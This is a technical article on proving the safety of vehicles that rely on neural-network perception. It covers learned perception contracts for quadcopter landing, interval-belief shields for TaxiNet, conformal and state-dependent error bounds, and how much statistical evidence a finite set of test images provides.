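The landing pad carries a printed marker similar to a QR code, and conventional software calculates the pad's position from the camera image. The quadcopter has to switch off its motors inside a box above the pad that is 10 centimetres long, 10 wide and 5 high. A motion-capture system in the room measures the quadcopter's position precisely, but the images arrive slightly later than those measurements. If the quadcopter moves at 1 metre per second and the image is 50 milliseconds old, the pad's calculated position is off by 5 centimetres, which is the whole sideways tolerance.

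An inverse perception contract takes the quadcopter's state and the pad's estimated position, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. A small neural network outputs the ellipsoid as 12 numbers, three for the centre and nine for the shape. Training penalizes the network for each true position that falls outside its ellipsoid and for the ellipsoid's volume. Without the volume penalty, the network could avoid the first penalty by always returning a very large ellipsoid.

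If the ellipsoid fits inside the landing box, the quadcopter lands by flying to the point directly above the ellipsoid's center, level with its top, and switching off its motors. Otherwise, it flies to the near surface of the ellipsoid and measures again. If the last ellipsoid contains the true position, the quadcopter is certain to be inside the box when its motors stop.

With the learned contract, the quadcopter landed correctly in all ten trials. When a tiny fixed ellipsoid replaced the contract, the quadcopter relied on its first estimate and missed the box in nine of ten trials. Sun and colleagues note that a new measurement is not guaranteed to be better than the last, so the quadcopter could in principle keep measuring and never land.

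The contract was trained on 5,000 measurements, and in a test flight the true position fell outside the ellipsoid in only 0.19% of cases. This figure must rest on more than the roughly 300 measurements that the paper describes, because one miss in 300 would be 0.33%. The researchers then let more images queue in the camera's buffer, which made them older. The miss rate rose to 0.93% with two images in the buffer, 4.07% with four and 11.05% with five. The ellipsoids are useful because they are tight, but their tightness also means they stop being valid when the delay changes.

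Sun and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the miss rate, which includes a term that grows with the square root of the ratio of weights to samples. The network has around 10,000 weights, twice the number of samples, so this bound is probably too loose to be informative here, and the test flights are better evidence.

### Shielding with interval probabilities

Preimages are of little use when perception makes rare but very large errors. TaxiNet sometimes confuses left and right headings, so the preimage of almost any estimate contains states that call for opposite commands, and no command is safe in all of them. Scarbro and Mangal track how likely each state is, so that a very improbable one does not rule out every command.

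The method is a form of shielding, in which a shield between the controller and the vehicle blocks commands that might be unsafe. A shield is easy to build when the vehicle's true state is known, because a table of the safe commands in each state is enough. Otherwise, the shield needs a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given all commands and estimates so far.

The belief depends on the network's error rates, which are estimated from a finite number of test images. Scarbro and Mangal therefore give each error rate an interval. The resulting model is an interval partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the next state depends on the command and on chance, and the controller cannot see the state directly. Because the error rates are intervals, the shield has to track a range of beliefs.

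Their two-state example shows one update. The vehicle is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise in state 2. The network now produces an estimate that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is at least

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and at most

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.87

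Suppose a command is safe only in state 1. The shield compares the lower figure for that state's probability with a threshold β, so it allows the command if β = 0.5 and blocks it if β = 0.6. With many states, the exact range of beliefs becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield keeps a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability. These limits always contain the exact range, though they may be wider than necessary. Scarbro and Mangal call the result an envelope.

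This was tested on the coarse TaxiNet model with 200 simulated runs of 20 steps. A run could end in a violation, get stuck because the shield blocked every command, or finish safely. The table compares the envelope with simpler shields, each at the threshold that gave it the fewest violations.

| What the shield uses | Violation | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest estimate only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
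| Which states are possible, without probabilities | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| One belief, from average error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Envelope of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The shield in the second row works much like a preimage that takes the whole drive into account. It treats a state with a probability of one in 10,000 the same as one with a probability of one half, and it blocks nearly every TaxiNet run. The envelope does far better than this shield and has fewer violations than the single belief. But when Scarbro and Mangal chose thresholds to maximise safe finishes, the single belief did better than the envelope, with 63% safe finishes and 36% violations. An operator who can easily rescue a stuck aircraft would prefer the envelope.

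The envelope was also compared, this time on simulated taxiing images, with a shield that uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible states at each step. At 99.5% confidence, the conformal shield had violations in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95% confidence, it never got stuck, but 75% of runs ended in a violation. The envelope had 32% violations and 46% stuck runs on the same images. The conformal shield processes each estimate separately and ignores the history, which probably explains why its results shift so sharply between stuck runs and violations.

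The envelope guarantees that if the true error rates lie within the intervals, the TaxiNet model stays safe for H steps with probability at least β^H. With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, this bound is 36%, while 66% of the simulated runs at that threshold had no violation. To guarantee 99% over 20 steps, β would have to be 0.9995. The shield already leaves more than a quarter of runs stuck at 0.95, so such a strict threshold would probably bring the aircraft to a standstill.

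The envelope's benefit depends on how closely each estimate identifies the state. In CartPole, a standard balancing task, the estimate nearly identifies the state, and every shield the researchers could run finished at least 97% of its runs safely. In a grid of 50 states with only three possible estimates, violations fell from 16% with the single belief to 5.5% with the envelope, but 80.5% of the envelope's runs got stuck.

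Computing time is another limit. For TaxiNet's 16 states, one envelope update takes 83 milliseconds, which is nearly 9,000 times as long as updating the single belief but fast enough for a slowly taxiing aircraft. For a task with 344 states, the envelope was too slow to run, so Scarbro and Mangal used a random sample of beliefs instead. Sampling can miss the worst case, so the guarantee no longer holds.

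## Estimating error bounds with a stated confidence

The contract for the AutoLand landing system contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates, but that figure describes images the researchers had already taken. To bound the error on a new image, an engineer must assume some connection between new images and old ones. One possible assumption is that the error changes only slowly as the vehicle moves, so it cannot be large right next to a place where it was small. Another is that new drives come from the same source as the recorded ones. The safety proof then depends on that assumption as well as on the bound.

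### Errors that change slowly with the state

Slow change is the assumption in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* by Dean, Matni, Recht and Ye. The dynamics are linear and known, and each state produces exactly one image, so the perception error is a fixed function e(x) of the state. At every training point x_d, the error is at most R₀. Within a radius r of that point, it changes by at most S per unit of distance:

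‖e(x) − e(x_d)‖ ≤ S ‖x − x_d‖

At distance D from a training point, the error is therefore at most R₀ + S D. This helps only if the vehicle stays near the training points, which in turn depends on the error. To break the circle, the four researchers calculate how far errors can push the vehicle. Let G be the gain of the controller, meaning that errors of at most 1 unit displace the vehicle by at most G units, however long they last. Let ρ be the greatest distance from the training points that the vehicle would reach with perfect perception. Then

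D ≤ ρ + G (R₀ + S D)

and if S G is below 1, this gives

D ≤ (ρ + G R₀) / (1 − S G)

The slope bound S holds only within the radius r, so the right-hand side must not exceed r. Written as a condition on the controller, this is

G ≤ (1 − ρ/r) / (S + R₀/r)

A controller that meets it keeps the vehicle within r of the training data, and the perception error never exceeds (Sρ + R₀) / (1 − S G). (The paper prints this bound without the S before ρ, but its own derivation gives the version here.)

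The toy car has a gain of 1, because a constant error of 10 centimetres eventually shifts it by 10 centimetres. Suppose the training images come from the centre of the lane, where the error is at most 5 centimetres, and S is 0.5. If the car starts 20 centimetres off centre, the formula bounds its distance from the centre at (20 + 5) / 0.5 = 50 centimetres, with errors of up to 30 centimetres. Following the car step by step shows that it never gets further out than the 20 centimetres at which it started. The general formula is looser because it adds the worst starting distance to the worst accumulated error, which do not occur together.

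The limit on the slope is harder to relax. With S = 1, the error can grow as fast as the distance, so the network may estimate that the car is at the centre wherever it actually is, and the car never steers back. Dean and colleagues prove that in a whole class of systems, once the gain reaches 1/S, some error function with slope S prevents the system from settling at its target.

S itself has to come from data. The method is to take many more images around each training point and record the steepest slope Ŝ. A steeper slope may lie between the samples, so the estimate needs a margin. If no gap between samples exceeds ε, the steepest slope occurs at least τ away from the training point, and the error changes by at most L per unit of distance anywhere nearby, then

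S ≤ Ŝ (1 + ε/τ) + L ε/τ

With an observed slope of 0.5, gaps of 1 centimetre, τ = 10 centimetres and L = 2, the bound on S is 0.75. But L is also a property of the unknown error function, so the data give a bound only with a second assumption about smoothness. The number of images needed also grows rapidly as more quantities vary. A grid with 50 steps per dimension takes 50 images when one quantity varies and 6.25 million when four do, and the sampling has to be repeated around every training point.

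The experiments used a simple point-mass vehicle, with drawn images of a blurry white circle and dashboard images from the CARLA simulator. For the CARLA images, one perception system was a network trained on about 30,000 examples, and another matched each image against about 200 reference images. Controllers designed with the condition kept the vehicle close to the training data. Standard controllers, which ignore how the error grows, drove the vehicle away from the data until perception and control failed together. The image-matching system can break the smoothness assumption when it finds no good match, but this apparently did not happen under the robust controller, which kept the vehicle where matches were easy to find.

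### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does without smoothness. It requires the past errors and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this requirement, whatever the distribution is. For a bound that the new error exceeds with probability at most α, sort the N past errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank

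⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and α = 0.05, that is the 95th smallest. To see why it works, add the new error to the 99 old ones. By exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest old error only if it has one of the top five ranks, which happens with a probability of 5%.

The method works however inaccurate the network is, but an inaccurate network gets a large bound. The 95% is an average over possible sets of past errors, so an unlucky set of 99 could give a bound that holds for only 91% of new errors.

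If there are too few past errors, the rank is higher than N and the bound is infinite. With 18 errors and α = 0.05, the bound would be the 19th smallest error, which doesn't exist. A finite bound needs at least 1/α − 1 errors, which is 19 in this example.

### The price of a long drive

A safety proof needs a bound that holds at every step of a run. The errors within a run are not exchangeable, because a car that misjudges the lane in one image will probably misjudge it in the next. But whole runs are exchangeable if they all start and proceed under the same random conditions. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) describes a common workaround, which is to calibrate a separate bound for each of the T steps, using the errors from all recorded runs at that step, and allow each bound a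 failure probability of α/T. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is α.

For the simulated lane-keeping car, a 20-second drive has T = 400 steps, so splitting α = 0.05 evenly among them allows each step a failure probability of only 0.000125. A finite bound then requires at least 7,999 calibration runs, or about 44 hours of driving. With that minimum, the bound for each step is the largest error at that step in any run, so one unusual image can determine it. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the total driving time, because it requires twice as many runs, each twice as long.

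The alternative is to reduce each run to one score, its largest error. Conformal prediction on these scores gives a single bound that holds for all steps of a new run at once, and 19 runs are enough, however long they are. But the bound has to cover the worst moment of the drive, so if the error reaches 40 centimetres at one dark junction and stays below 5 centimetres everywhere else, the proof has to allow for 40 centimetres everywhere.

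Weighting the errors can reduce this problem. The score becomes the largest weighted error, with small weights for steps where errors tend to be large. Dividing the resulting bound by a step's weight gives the bound for that step. Matthew Cleaveland and three co-authors published a way to optimise the weights in 2024. Their method uses one set of runs to choose the weights and another to set the bound.

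### Bounds that depend on where the vehicle is

Different drives may reach the dark junction at different times. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore ties the error bound to the vehicle's state instead of the time since the start. The state affects how large the errors are. For example, camera images blur more at high speed, and laser beams reflect badly at certain angles to a wall.

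The method divides the states into M regions and splits the permitted failure probability α among them. In each region, a run's score is its largest error while the vehicle is there, and conformal prediction turns these scores into an error bound η for that region. By the union bound, the error stays within the current region's bound throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α. Splitting α among a few regions requires far fewer runs than splitting it among all the steps. With α = 0.05 and equal shares, each of seven regions needs at least 139 runs that visit it, while each of 90 separate steps needs at least 1,799 runs.

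The result is a perception contract in which M(x) contains every estimate within η of the true value. A whole run of fixed length conforms to this contract with a stated probability, a guarantee that the lane-keeping contracts lacked.

The researchers try to choose regions that keep the later reachable sets small. Computing those sets for every candidate division would take too long, so they minimise a weighted sum of the bounds. The sum gives more weight to regions the vehicle visits frequently and to early steps, where an error has more time to grow. A genetic algorithm starts with 1,000 random divisions. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest by recombining and altering the divisions it kept.

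In the first version, from February 2025, every region has an equal share of α. In the December version, Geng and colleagues let the algorithm choose the shares too. It can give a larger share to a region with a few very large errors, so that the bound leaves those errors out, and a smaller share to a region where all errors are small, which raises that region's bound only slightly. Both versions use one set of runs to choose the regions and another to compute the bounds. Otherwise the algorithm could favour regions whose errors happened to be small in the calibration runs, and errors in new runs would exceed the bounds too often.

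The verification tool Verisig then computes the vehicle's reachable sets, allowing every perception error up to the region's bound at each step. This part is an ordinary worst-case proof. If the error bounds hold throughout a run, the vehicle stays inside the computed sets. The bounds hold throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α, so the vehicle stays inside the sets with at least that probability.

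A set that straddles two regions has two error bounds, so Verisig has to split it and follow the parts separately. These branches can split again and soon become too many to compute. Waite's group delete a branch when another one contains it. With seven regions, this cut the average computing time in their test from 11,605 seconds to 5,249 without making the sets any larger. When there are too many branches, the December version also groups those whose centres lie close together and replaces each group with one set that contains all its members. This can add states that the vehicle can't reach but never removes any that it can reach, so the proof remains valid but becomes less precise.

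### Mountain car and racing car

Both papers test the method on Mountain Car, a standard control task in which a weak car has to swing up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. A network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image, and the controller also receives the exact velocity. The researchers trained the network on images with varied contrast but no blur, then blurred the images in all 4,000 recorded runs. This made the network's errors depend strongly on the car's position. The calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so conformal prediction could account for it.

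The track is 1.8 units long. With one error bound for all positions, the widest reachable set in the February study covered 0.939 units, more than half the track. Using seven equal regions reduced this to 0.203, and using seven regions chosen by the genetic algorithm reduced it to 0.115. The placement of the regions matters a great deal, since going from four equal regions to five more than doubled the width of the widest set.

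The weighted time-based bounds gave 0.225 in that study, almost twice the best region-based result. In the December study, the time-based method had more runs for choosing its weights, which narrowed the gap. The next table compares the best version of the time-based method with regions that have individual shares of α. All the bounds are meant to hold for 95% of runs.

| Error bound | Widths added over 90 steps | Widest set | Computing time | Test runs within the bound |
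|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |
| 2 regions | 9.496 | 0.434 | 96 hours | 95.2% |
| 4 regions | 5.254 | 0.166 | 111 hours | 95.2% |
| 7 regions | 4.362 | 0.114 | 283 hours | 94.8% |

Seven regions make the sets 21% smaller in total than time-based bounds do, but take almost six times as much computing time. Setting the shares individually contributed almost nothing to this reduction, since seven regions with equal shares gave a total of 4.360. The two coverage figures below 95% are within the normal variation for 2,000 test runs.

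The other test simulates a one-tenth-scale racing car turning a corner in a corridor. A network and a filter use 21 laser distance measurements to estimate the car's position relative to a planned path. The controller always steers 15 degrees to one side or the other, so the computation branches whenever the sign of the estimate is uncertain. The regions are rectangles on the floor. Most of the perception error occurs near the corner.

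Here the advantage of region-based bounds nearly disappears. The smallest total area of the reachable sets was 2.456 square metres with regions and 2.469 with time-based bounds. The best region-based proof kept the car at least 21.1 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20.0 for the best time-based one. At constant throttle, every run probably reaches the corner at about the same time, so time predicts the error nearly as well as position does. The region-based bounds held for about 97% of test runs, more than the required 95%, because the union bound over regions is conservative. They still gave slightly smaller sets, so a less conservative way to combine the regions might increase the advantage.

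The limit on branches had a larger effect than the choice of bound. With at most 25 branches, the proof took 49 hours and guaranteed a distance of only 9 centimetres between the car and the wall. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 20.95 centimetres. Raising the limit to 500 tripled the time without improving the distance, because the car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before the number of branches reaches 100.

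These guarantees apply only to runs that resemble the recorded ones and use the same controller. A new controller takes the car to different states, which changes the errors that occur. In principle, the engineer then needs new runs, even if the network and the weather stay the same. Dean's bound, by contrast, holds at every state near the training data, however the vehicle gets there.

### Ranges instead of estimated probabilities

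The crosswalk and taxiing studies mostly relied on estimated rates of missed obstacles and confused headings, and these estimates can be too optimistic. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each estimated rate with a range and compute the worst case over all the ranges.

Their system is a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle once a detector has found it. The construction has three steps:

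1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate. This standard interval contains the true rate with at least the chosen confidence.
3. Widen the interval to allow for changes in the detection rate within the bin.

Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in all 300 test images from one distance bin. The estimated detection rate is 100%, and in a model that uses this estimate, the detector never misses at that distance. But the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 98.8% to 100%. If the intervals for 20 bins must all be correct with 95% confidence, each is allowed a failure probability of only 0.05/20, and the lower end drops to 97.8%.

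The interval must be widened because it covers only the average rate in the bin, and a car may pass through the bin's worst part. In one experiment, the true detection rate follows a known curve, falling from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40. A single bin for that stretch has an average near 50%, which is wrong at both ends. Cleaveland's group estimate how much the rate changes across a bin by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to all the data. If the fitted curve changes by 24 percentage points, they extend the interval by 24 points in each direction. Using larger bins puts more images in each, which narrows the Clopper-Pearson intervals but increases the widening needed.

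With these ranges, the closed loop can be modelled as an interval Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which some probabilities are known only to lie in a range and some steps have several possible outcomes with no probabilities assigned. PRISM, the program from the taxiing study, computes the lowest and highest probability of safety that the model allows. With the chosen confidence, the true probability of safety lies between these two values, provided the widening in step 3 is large enough. That condition is an assumption about the detector's behaviour inside each bin, and Cleaveland and colleagues leave its theoretical study to future work.

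In a test on the known curve, with the car starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, the computed range contained the true probability of safety for every bin width tried. Without the widening, it did so only for very small bins. With the widening, however, the range becomes very wide when the bins are large.

The more realistic test used the detector YOLO11 in CARLA. To measure detection rates, the researchers drove towards a parked car 500 times at 6 metres per second and collected 181,000 images. They then made 500 separate drives with the braking system on, again from 50 metres at 20 metres per second, and 330 of them ended in a crash. The true probability of safety is therefore about 34%. For every bin width, the full method's range contained this probability, while a model built from estimated rates missed it.

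Clopper-Pearson intervals also require independent images. The 181,000 images came from 500 drives, about 360 per drive, and neighbouring ones look almost the same. They contain less information than 181,000 independent images would, so the intervals are narrower than they should be. The widening may have made up for this here, in which case the test's success hides the problem.

### A hard guarantee with a fitted bound

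*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) returns to the kind of worst-case control that Dean's group used and extends it to nonlinear vehicles. A large pretrained vision network turns each image into features, and a small trained network reduces these to a few numbers that should be a linear function of the vehicle's state. The perception error r is the difference between these numbers and that function. The bound on this error, b(x), is a polynomial in the vehicle's state x, which can include its position in a car park.

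To fit the polynomial, the method takes calibration images with known states x_i and errors r_i, and solves

minimise Σ b(x_i) + μ Σ ξ_i + a penalty for large coefficients

subject to b(x_i) ≥ r_i − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

Minimizing the first sum lowers the bound. The constraints keep it above the errors, except that each error may exceed it by ξ_i, with a penalty weighted by μ. A few outliers can therefore stay above the bound instead of raising it for all the states around them. Unlike the rank in conformal prediction, μ does not correspond to any probability that a new error stays below the bound.

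The controller uses the error bound to plan. In one simulation, a car crosses a car park under an overhead camera, and a nearly opaque patch hides the middle of the scene. The bound is large there, so the planner takes the car around the patch, which keeps the set of possible positions small. A controller that plans as if perception were perfect drives through the patch and ends up with much more uncertainty about the car's position.

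Leeman and colleagues write that the method provides "hard guarantees on safety given a valid overbound". The overbound, b(x), is valid if no error exceeds it anywhere the vehicle may go. They tested it at 500 random states in the car park. It covered 91.4% of the errors with 50 calibration images, 97.4% with 250, and 99% with either 500 or 1,500.

A drive in the car park has 30 steps. If the perception error independently had a 99% chance of staying under the bound at each step, it would stay under the bound at every step in only 74% of drives. The real share may be higher because the planned path avoids the hardest part of the scene. Exceeding the bound once also need not cause a collision. In 750 simulated drives, 1.6% broke a constraint, compared with 6.5% for the controller that assumes perfect perception. A hard guarantee would rule out all violations if its conditions were met.

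The violations could also come from simplifying the vehicle dynamics. The proof requires a bound on the error from treating the nonlinear vehicle as linear near its planned path, but the experiments leave this term out. Leeman's group justify the omission by saying that the vehicles met every constraint in practice, which conflicts with the car's 1.6% violation rate. Restoring the term would show whether the violations come from perception or from the simplified dynamics.

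Moving the system to a new place only requires refitting b(x), which takes far fewer images than retraining the network. The researchers consider the bound most reliable near the data used to fit it, and suggest conformal prediction for a statistical guarantee. They also ran the method on a small wheeled robot in an office, with a constant bound that covered 99.8% of the errors along its path. In all three runs, the robot avoided the furniture and stayed inside the computed sets. Three successes are weak evidence about the failure rate, since a robot that failed half the time would still have a one in eight chance of succeeding in all three runs.

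## What the proof still guarantees when its bound is an estimate

The safety theorem for perception contracts assumes that every estimate lies inside the contract, in every state the vehicle can reach and under all the covered conditions. A finite set of test images can't show this, but it can support a weaker statement about the violation rate, which is the share of estimates that fall outside the contract. If the images are drawn from a distribution D, a test with confidence 1 − δ can show that the violation rate under D is at most ε.

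| | What the theorem assumes | What test images can support |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Every estimate lies in M(x) | At most a fraction ε of estimates lie outside M(x) |
| Scope | All reachable states and covered conditions | Images drawn from D |
| Certainty | Absolute | Confidence 1 − δ |
| Conclusion | The vehicle never leaves the invariant R | The vehicle stays in R for T steps with probability at least 1 − Tε |

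The original proof's induction still shows that the vehicle stays in R throughout a drive if all T estimates lie inside the contract. By the union bound, the probability that at least one estimate lies outside is at most Tε, so this guarantee weakens with every image, unlike the theorem's. The bound requires the images in the drive to follow D on average, but they may depend on one another in any way.

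Hsieh and colleagues measured the share of estimates inside each circle, but they say it should not be interpreted as "a probability of system-level safety" unless someone knows how D relates to the states and conditions the car will meet. Astorga and colleagues give a similar warning about a contract learned from images: "this does not mean the system is safe under the environment".

### How far 24,144 images go

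Astorga's group trained their lane-keeping contracts on 24,144 simulated images. Suppose someone now draws the same number of fresh images independently from D, tests a fixed contract on them, and finds no violation. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^24,144

It equals 5% when p is 0.000124. The test therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a violation rate of at most 1.24 in 10,000.

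At 20 images per second, a 20-second drive has 400 images, and the union bound on the probability of at least one violation is 400 × 0.000124, or about 5%. An hour has 72,000 images, which gives 893%. The bound passes 100% after less than seven minutes and is useless from then on. A sharper inequality would not help, because if the violation rate really were 1.24 in 10,000 and violations occurred independently, only about one hour-long drive in 7,600 would have no violations.

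The 5% probability of a violation describes future drives, while the 95% confidence describes the test. If the true violation rate were above 1.24 in 10,000, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no violations. An engineer can choose another confidence level for the same images and get a different limit on the violation rate.

| Confidence | Violation rate at most | Any violation in 20 seconds at most |
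|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 in 10,000 | 3.8% |
| 95% | 1.24 in 10,000 | 5.0% |
| 99% | 1.91 in 10,000 | 7.6% |
| 99.9% | 2.86 in 10,000 | 11.4% |

Covering a longer drive takes many more additional images than raising the confidence level. A 5% limit for a whole hour at 95% confidence would take about 4.3 million clean images.

The statistical guarantee is much weaker than the theorem, but it is also much harder to invalidate. A single violation among the 24,144 images would refute the theorem's premise, but it would only raise the 95% limit on the violation rate from 1.24 to 1.96 in 10,000.

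Sixty test drives of 20 seconds contain nearly the same number of images. If none of the drives ended in a crash, that would support a crash probability of at most 4.9% with 95% confidence, without any contract or proof. So the contract does not improve this figure, but its result carries over to other speeds and road surfaces in the environment model, and testers can place the camera in dangerous positions without driving there.

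### Six environments

The calculation so far does not account for what causes the errors. The 24,144 training images show three types of road, each by day and at dawn, with about 4,000 images for each of the six combinations. If the errors depend mainly on light and road type, estimates from images in the same combination tend to be right or wrong together.

Two networks could both have a violation rate of 1.24 in 10,000 images. One violates its contract occasionally in every kind of weather, so that about 5% of 20-second drives contain a violation. The other violates it only in one drive out of 8,000, where low sun makes it wrong in every image. The union bound is correct for both. But testing without low sun will reveal no violations by the second network, however many images are tested.

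For a claim about new environments, the sample size is the number of environments. Suppose the six combinations were random draws from all the environments the car will meet, and the network conformed in each of them. The 95% upper limit on the share of environments in which it fails is then

1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 39%

Light alone has only two cases, day and dawn, so its limit is 78%. A million more images of the same six combinations would leave both this limit and the 39% unchanged. The engineer would need 299 randomly drawn environments without a failure to bring the limit down to 1%. Even the 39% assumes that the six combinations were drawn at random, but the researchers chose them deliberately.

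One reply is to limit the claim to the six combinations, which is accurate but covers very little driving. A better one is to treat each whole drive as one sample, as Geng and colleagues do with their conformal bounds. If 59 one-hour drives, each under independently drawn conditions, contain no violation, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of such drives contain one. These drives have about 4.2 million images, nearly as many as in the single-hour calculation above, but the images within a drive no longer need to be independent. Lowering the limit from 5% to one in a million would take about three million one-hour drives, or 340 years of non-stop driving.

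### Why a violation need not cause a crash

These figures bound the probability of a contract violation, which does not necessarily cause a crash. All 30 approved AutoLand flights, for example, stayed inside their boxes even though some estimates fell outside the contract.

To use this in a proof, an engineer has to show that the vehicle recovers. Take the toy car, whose next position is (x − w)/2 for a perception error w, in a lane that extends 2 metres to each side. Suppose the error is normally at most 0.5 metres but occasionally reaches 2.75. No single error bound above 2 metres keeps the car in its lane, so the original proof fails. It can be repaired if large errors never occur in two successive images:

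1. After a normal estimate, the car is at most (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 metres from the centre.
2. After a large error that follows a normal estimate, it is at most (1.25 + 2.75)/2 = 2 metres from the centre, which is still in the lane.
3. The next estimate is normal again, so step 1 applies.

Two large errors in a row could leave the car 2.375 metres from the centre. The repaired proof therefore needs a limit on how much harm one violation can do, a recovery time, and evidence that violations rarely occur closer together than the recovery time.

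The first two can come from the vehicle's mechanics. The simulated lane-keeping car travels 14 centimetres per time step and can steer by at most 35 degrees, so a single estimate, however wrong, can move the car sideways by at most 14 centimetres and turn it by less than 3 degrees.

The probability of successive violations depends heavily on whether violations are independent. At a rate of 1.24 in 10,000, the probability of two successive violations somewhere in 400 images is about 6 in a million if they are. Without that assumption, the best upper limit is 2.5%, half the limit for at least one violation, because each pair requires two violations. Bad light usually lasts longer than the twentieth of a second between images, so violations may not be independent, and an engineer would have to use the 2.5% limit or measure the gaps between violations in recorded drives.

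### States the test did not sample

The training images for the lane-keeping contracts were spread evenly over the starting states, but a well-steered car spends most of its time near the centre. Suppose the car stays in one tenth of the sampled states and visits that tenth evenly. If all the violations lie there, the car meets them ten times as often as the test did, and the limit for 20 seconds rises from 5% to 50%.

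Astorga's group removed this mismatch by testing on images from 800 simulated drives. However, such drives contain few images from the edge of the lane, where an error does the most harm. If a violation pushes the car there, the car has to rely on estimates that have had little testing.

Changing the controller also breaks the match, even if the change is meant to make the car more cautious. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls the resulting change in the data an endogenous distribution shift, because the system itself causes it. In the paper's setting, a vehicle drives among others that react to it, and its safety margins come from prediction errors recorded under a controller without margins. Once the vehicle keeps its distance, the others behave differently and the prediction errors change. The paper proposes looking for margins that are still right after the other vehicles have reacted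 to them.

An engineer can do the same with a camera by recording new drives after each change to the controller until the error bound settles, though whether it settles depends on the system. Freezing the controller before the final test is simpler, but then every later update to the steering software needs a new test.

A more robust approach is to test each part of the state space separately, so that it doesn't matter how often the car goes there. If the 24,144 images were fresh test images, each of the 40 regions in Astorga's study would have about 600. For all 40 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each can have at most a 0.05/40 probability of being wrong. If the tests found no violations, the limit on the violation rate in each region would be 1.1%. That is about 90 times the overall limit, and the union bound would pass 100% after 4.5 seconds. The result would also still depend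 partly on the controller, because the car's distribution within each region would have to match the test's.

### Images used twice

The real 24,144 images could not have served as the test set in these calculations, because Perceptor built its contracts from them. In a safe region, its decision tree has to contain every training pair, so testing on those pairs would find no violations however badly the contract fitted new images. A contract that simply listed the 24,144 recorded pairs would also pass, even though nearly every new estimate would violate it.

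The engineer can address this by fitting the contract to half of the images and testing it on the other half, which doubles the 95% limit to 2.48 in 10,000. But the held-back images stop being an independent test once someone looks at the result, adjusts the contract and tests it on them again, because after enough rounds the contract fits those images too.

An engineer can allow for choosing among several contracts by listing the candidates in advance. With 20 contracts and one test set, each test is allowed a 0.05/20 probability of misleading. The limit for any contract that passes is then 2.48 in 10,000, the same as if half the images had been given up. This method doesn't work for contracts that someone invents after seeing the results.

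### Simulated images and wrong vehicle models

All these images came from a simulator, and the network may make larger errors on images from a real camera. The network needs to make similar errors on simulated and real images, but the pixels don't need to match.

A modest number of real images can help check a contract estimated in simulation. An engineer might use the simulator to find the regions and conditions where the contract is weak, then take real pictures there with accurate position sensors. If 300 independent real images show no violations, the violation rate in those conditions is at most 1% at 95% confidence. A 1% rate is much too high for a long drive, but the test would probably reveal a badly wrong simulator.

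Still images can't show whether the car skids further than its equations of motion allow. Instrumented test drives can, by recording the car's position before and after each step. A step then counts as a failure if either the estimate or the car's movement falls outside its permitted set. If there are no failures and the steps are independent, the same limit of 1.24 in 10,000 covers both kinds of error. But the drives would have to include wet and icy roads, which are hard to arrange and dangerous to drive.

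Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) describe these gaps in common terms in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* An abstract guarantee is proved about a model and the data used to build it, while an operational guarantee is a claim about a real system in its surroundings. The abstract guarantee carries over to the real system only if certain assumptions hold. The researchers collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time safety, and found that the papers often underspecified those about sensing and perception.

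Their worked example is the assumption that there is no distribution shift. The taxiing study also relies on this assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider relaxing it a challenging task for future research.

If at most 1% of drives take place in conditions unlike those tested, the probability of a violation rises by at most one percentage point, but that 1% is hard to know. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) notes that some existing methods require a known limit on how far conditions shift from those tested, while others require fresh ground truth during operation. Its own method requires neither. It widens the error margin whenever the network's measured uncertainty rises, but the evidence that this keeps a system safe is empirical.

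### Checking a new environment against the verified model

Peper and colleagues verify a model built from data in one environment, then collect data in a new environment and calculate the probability that the model still applies there. If that probability is low, confidence in the guarantee falls. Without this check, the guarantee could become false without anyone noticing.

The first step divides the vehicle's possible states and estimates into small cells. For each state cell, the method counts how often the perception system produced each estimate and computes an interval for that estimate's probability. The controller and the equations of motion then determine which cells the vehicle can reach next. The result is an interval Markov decision process, the kind of model that Cleaveland and colleagues used for braking.

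In the second step, PRISM computes the lowest probability of safe behaviour that the intervals allow, written 1 − β. If the intervals contain the true probabilities with confidence 1 − α, the first guarantee follows:

with confidence 1 − α, a drive in the old environment is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

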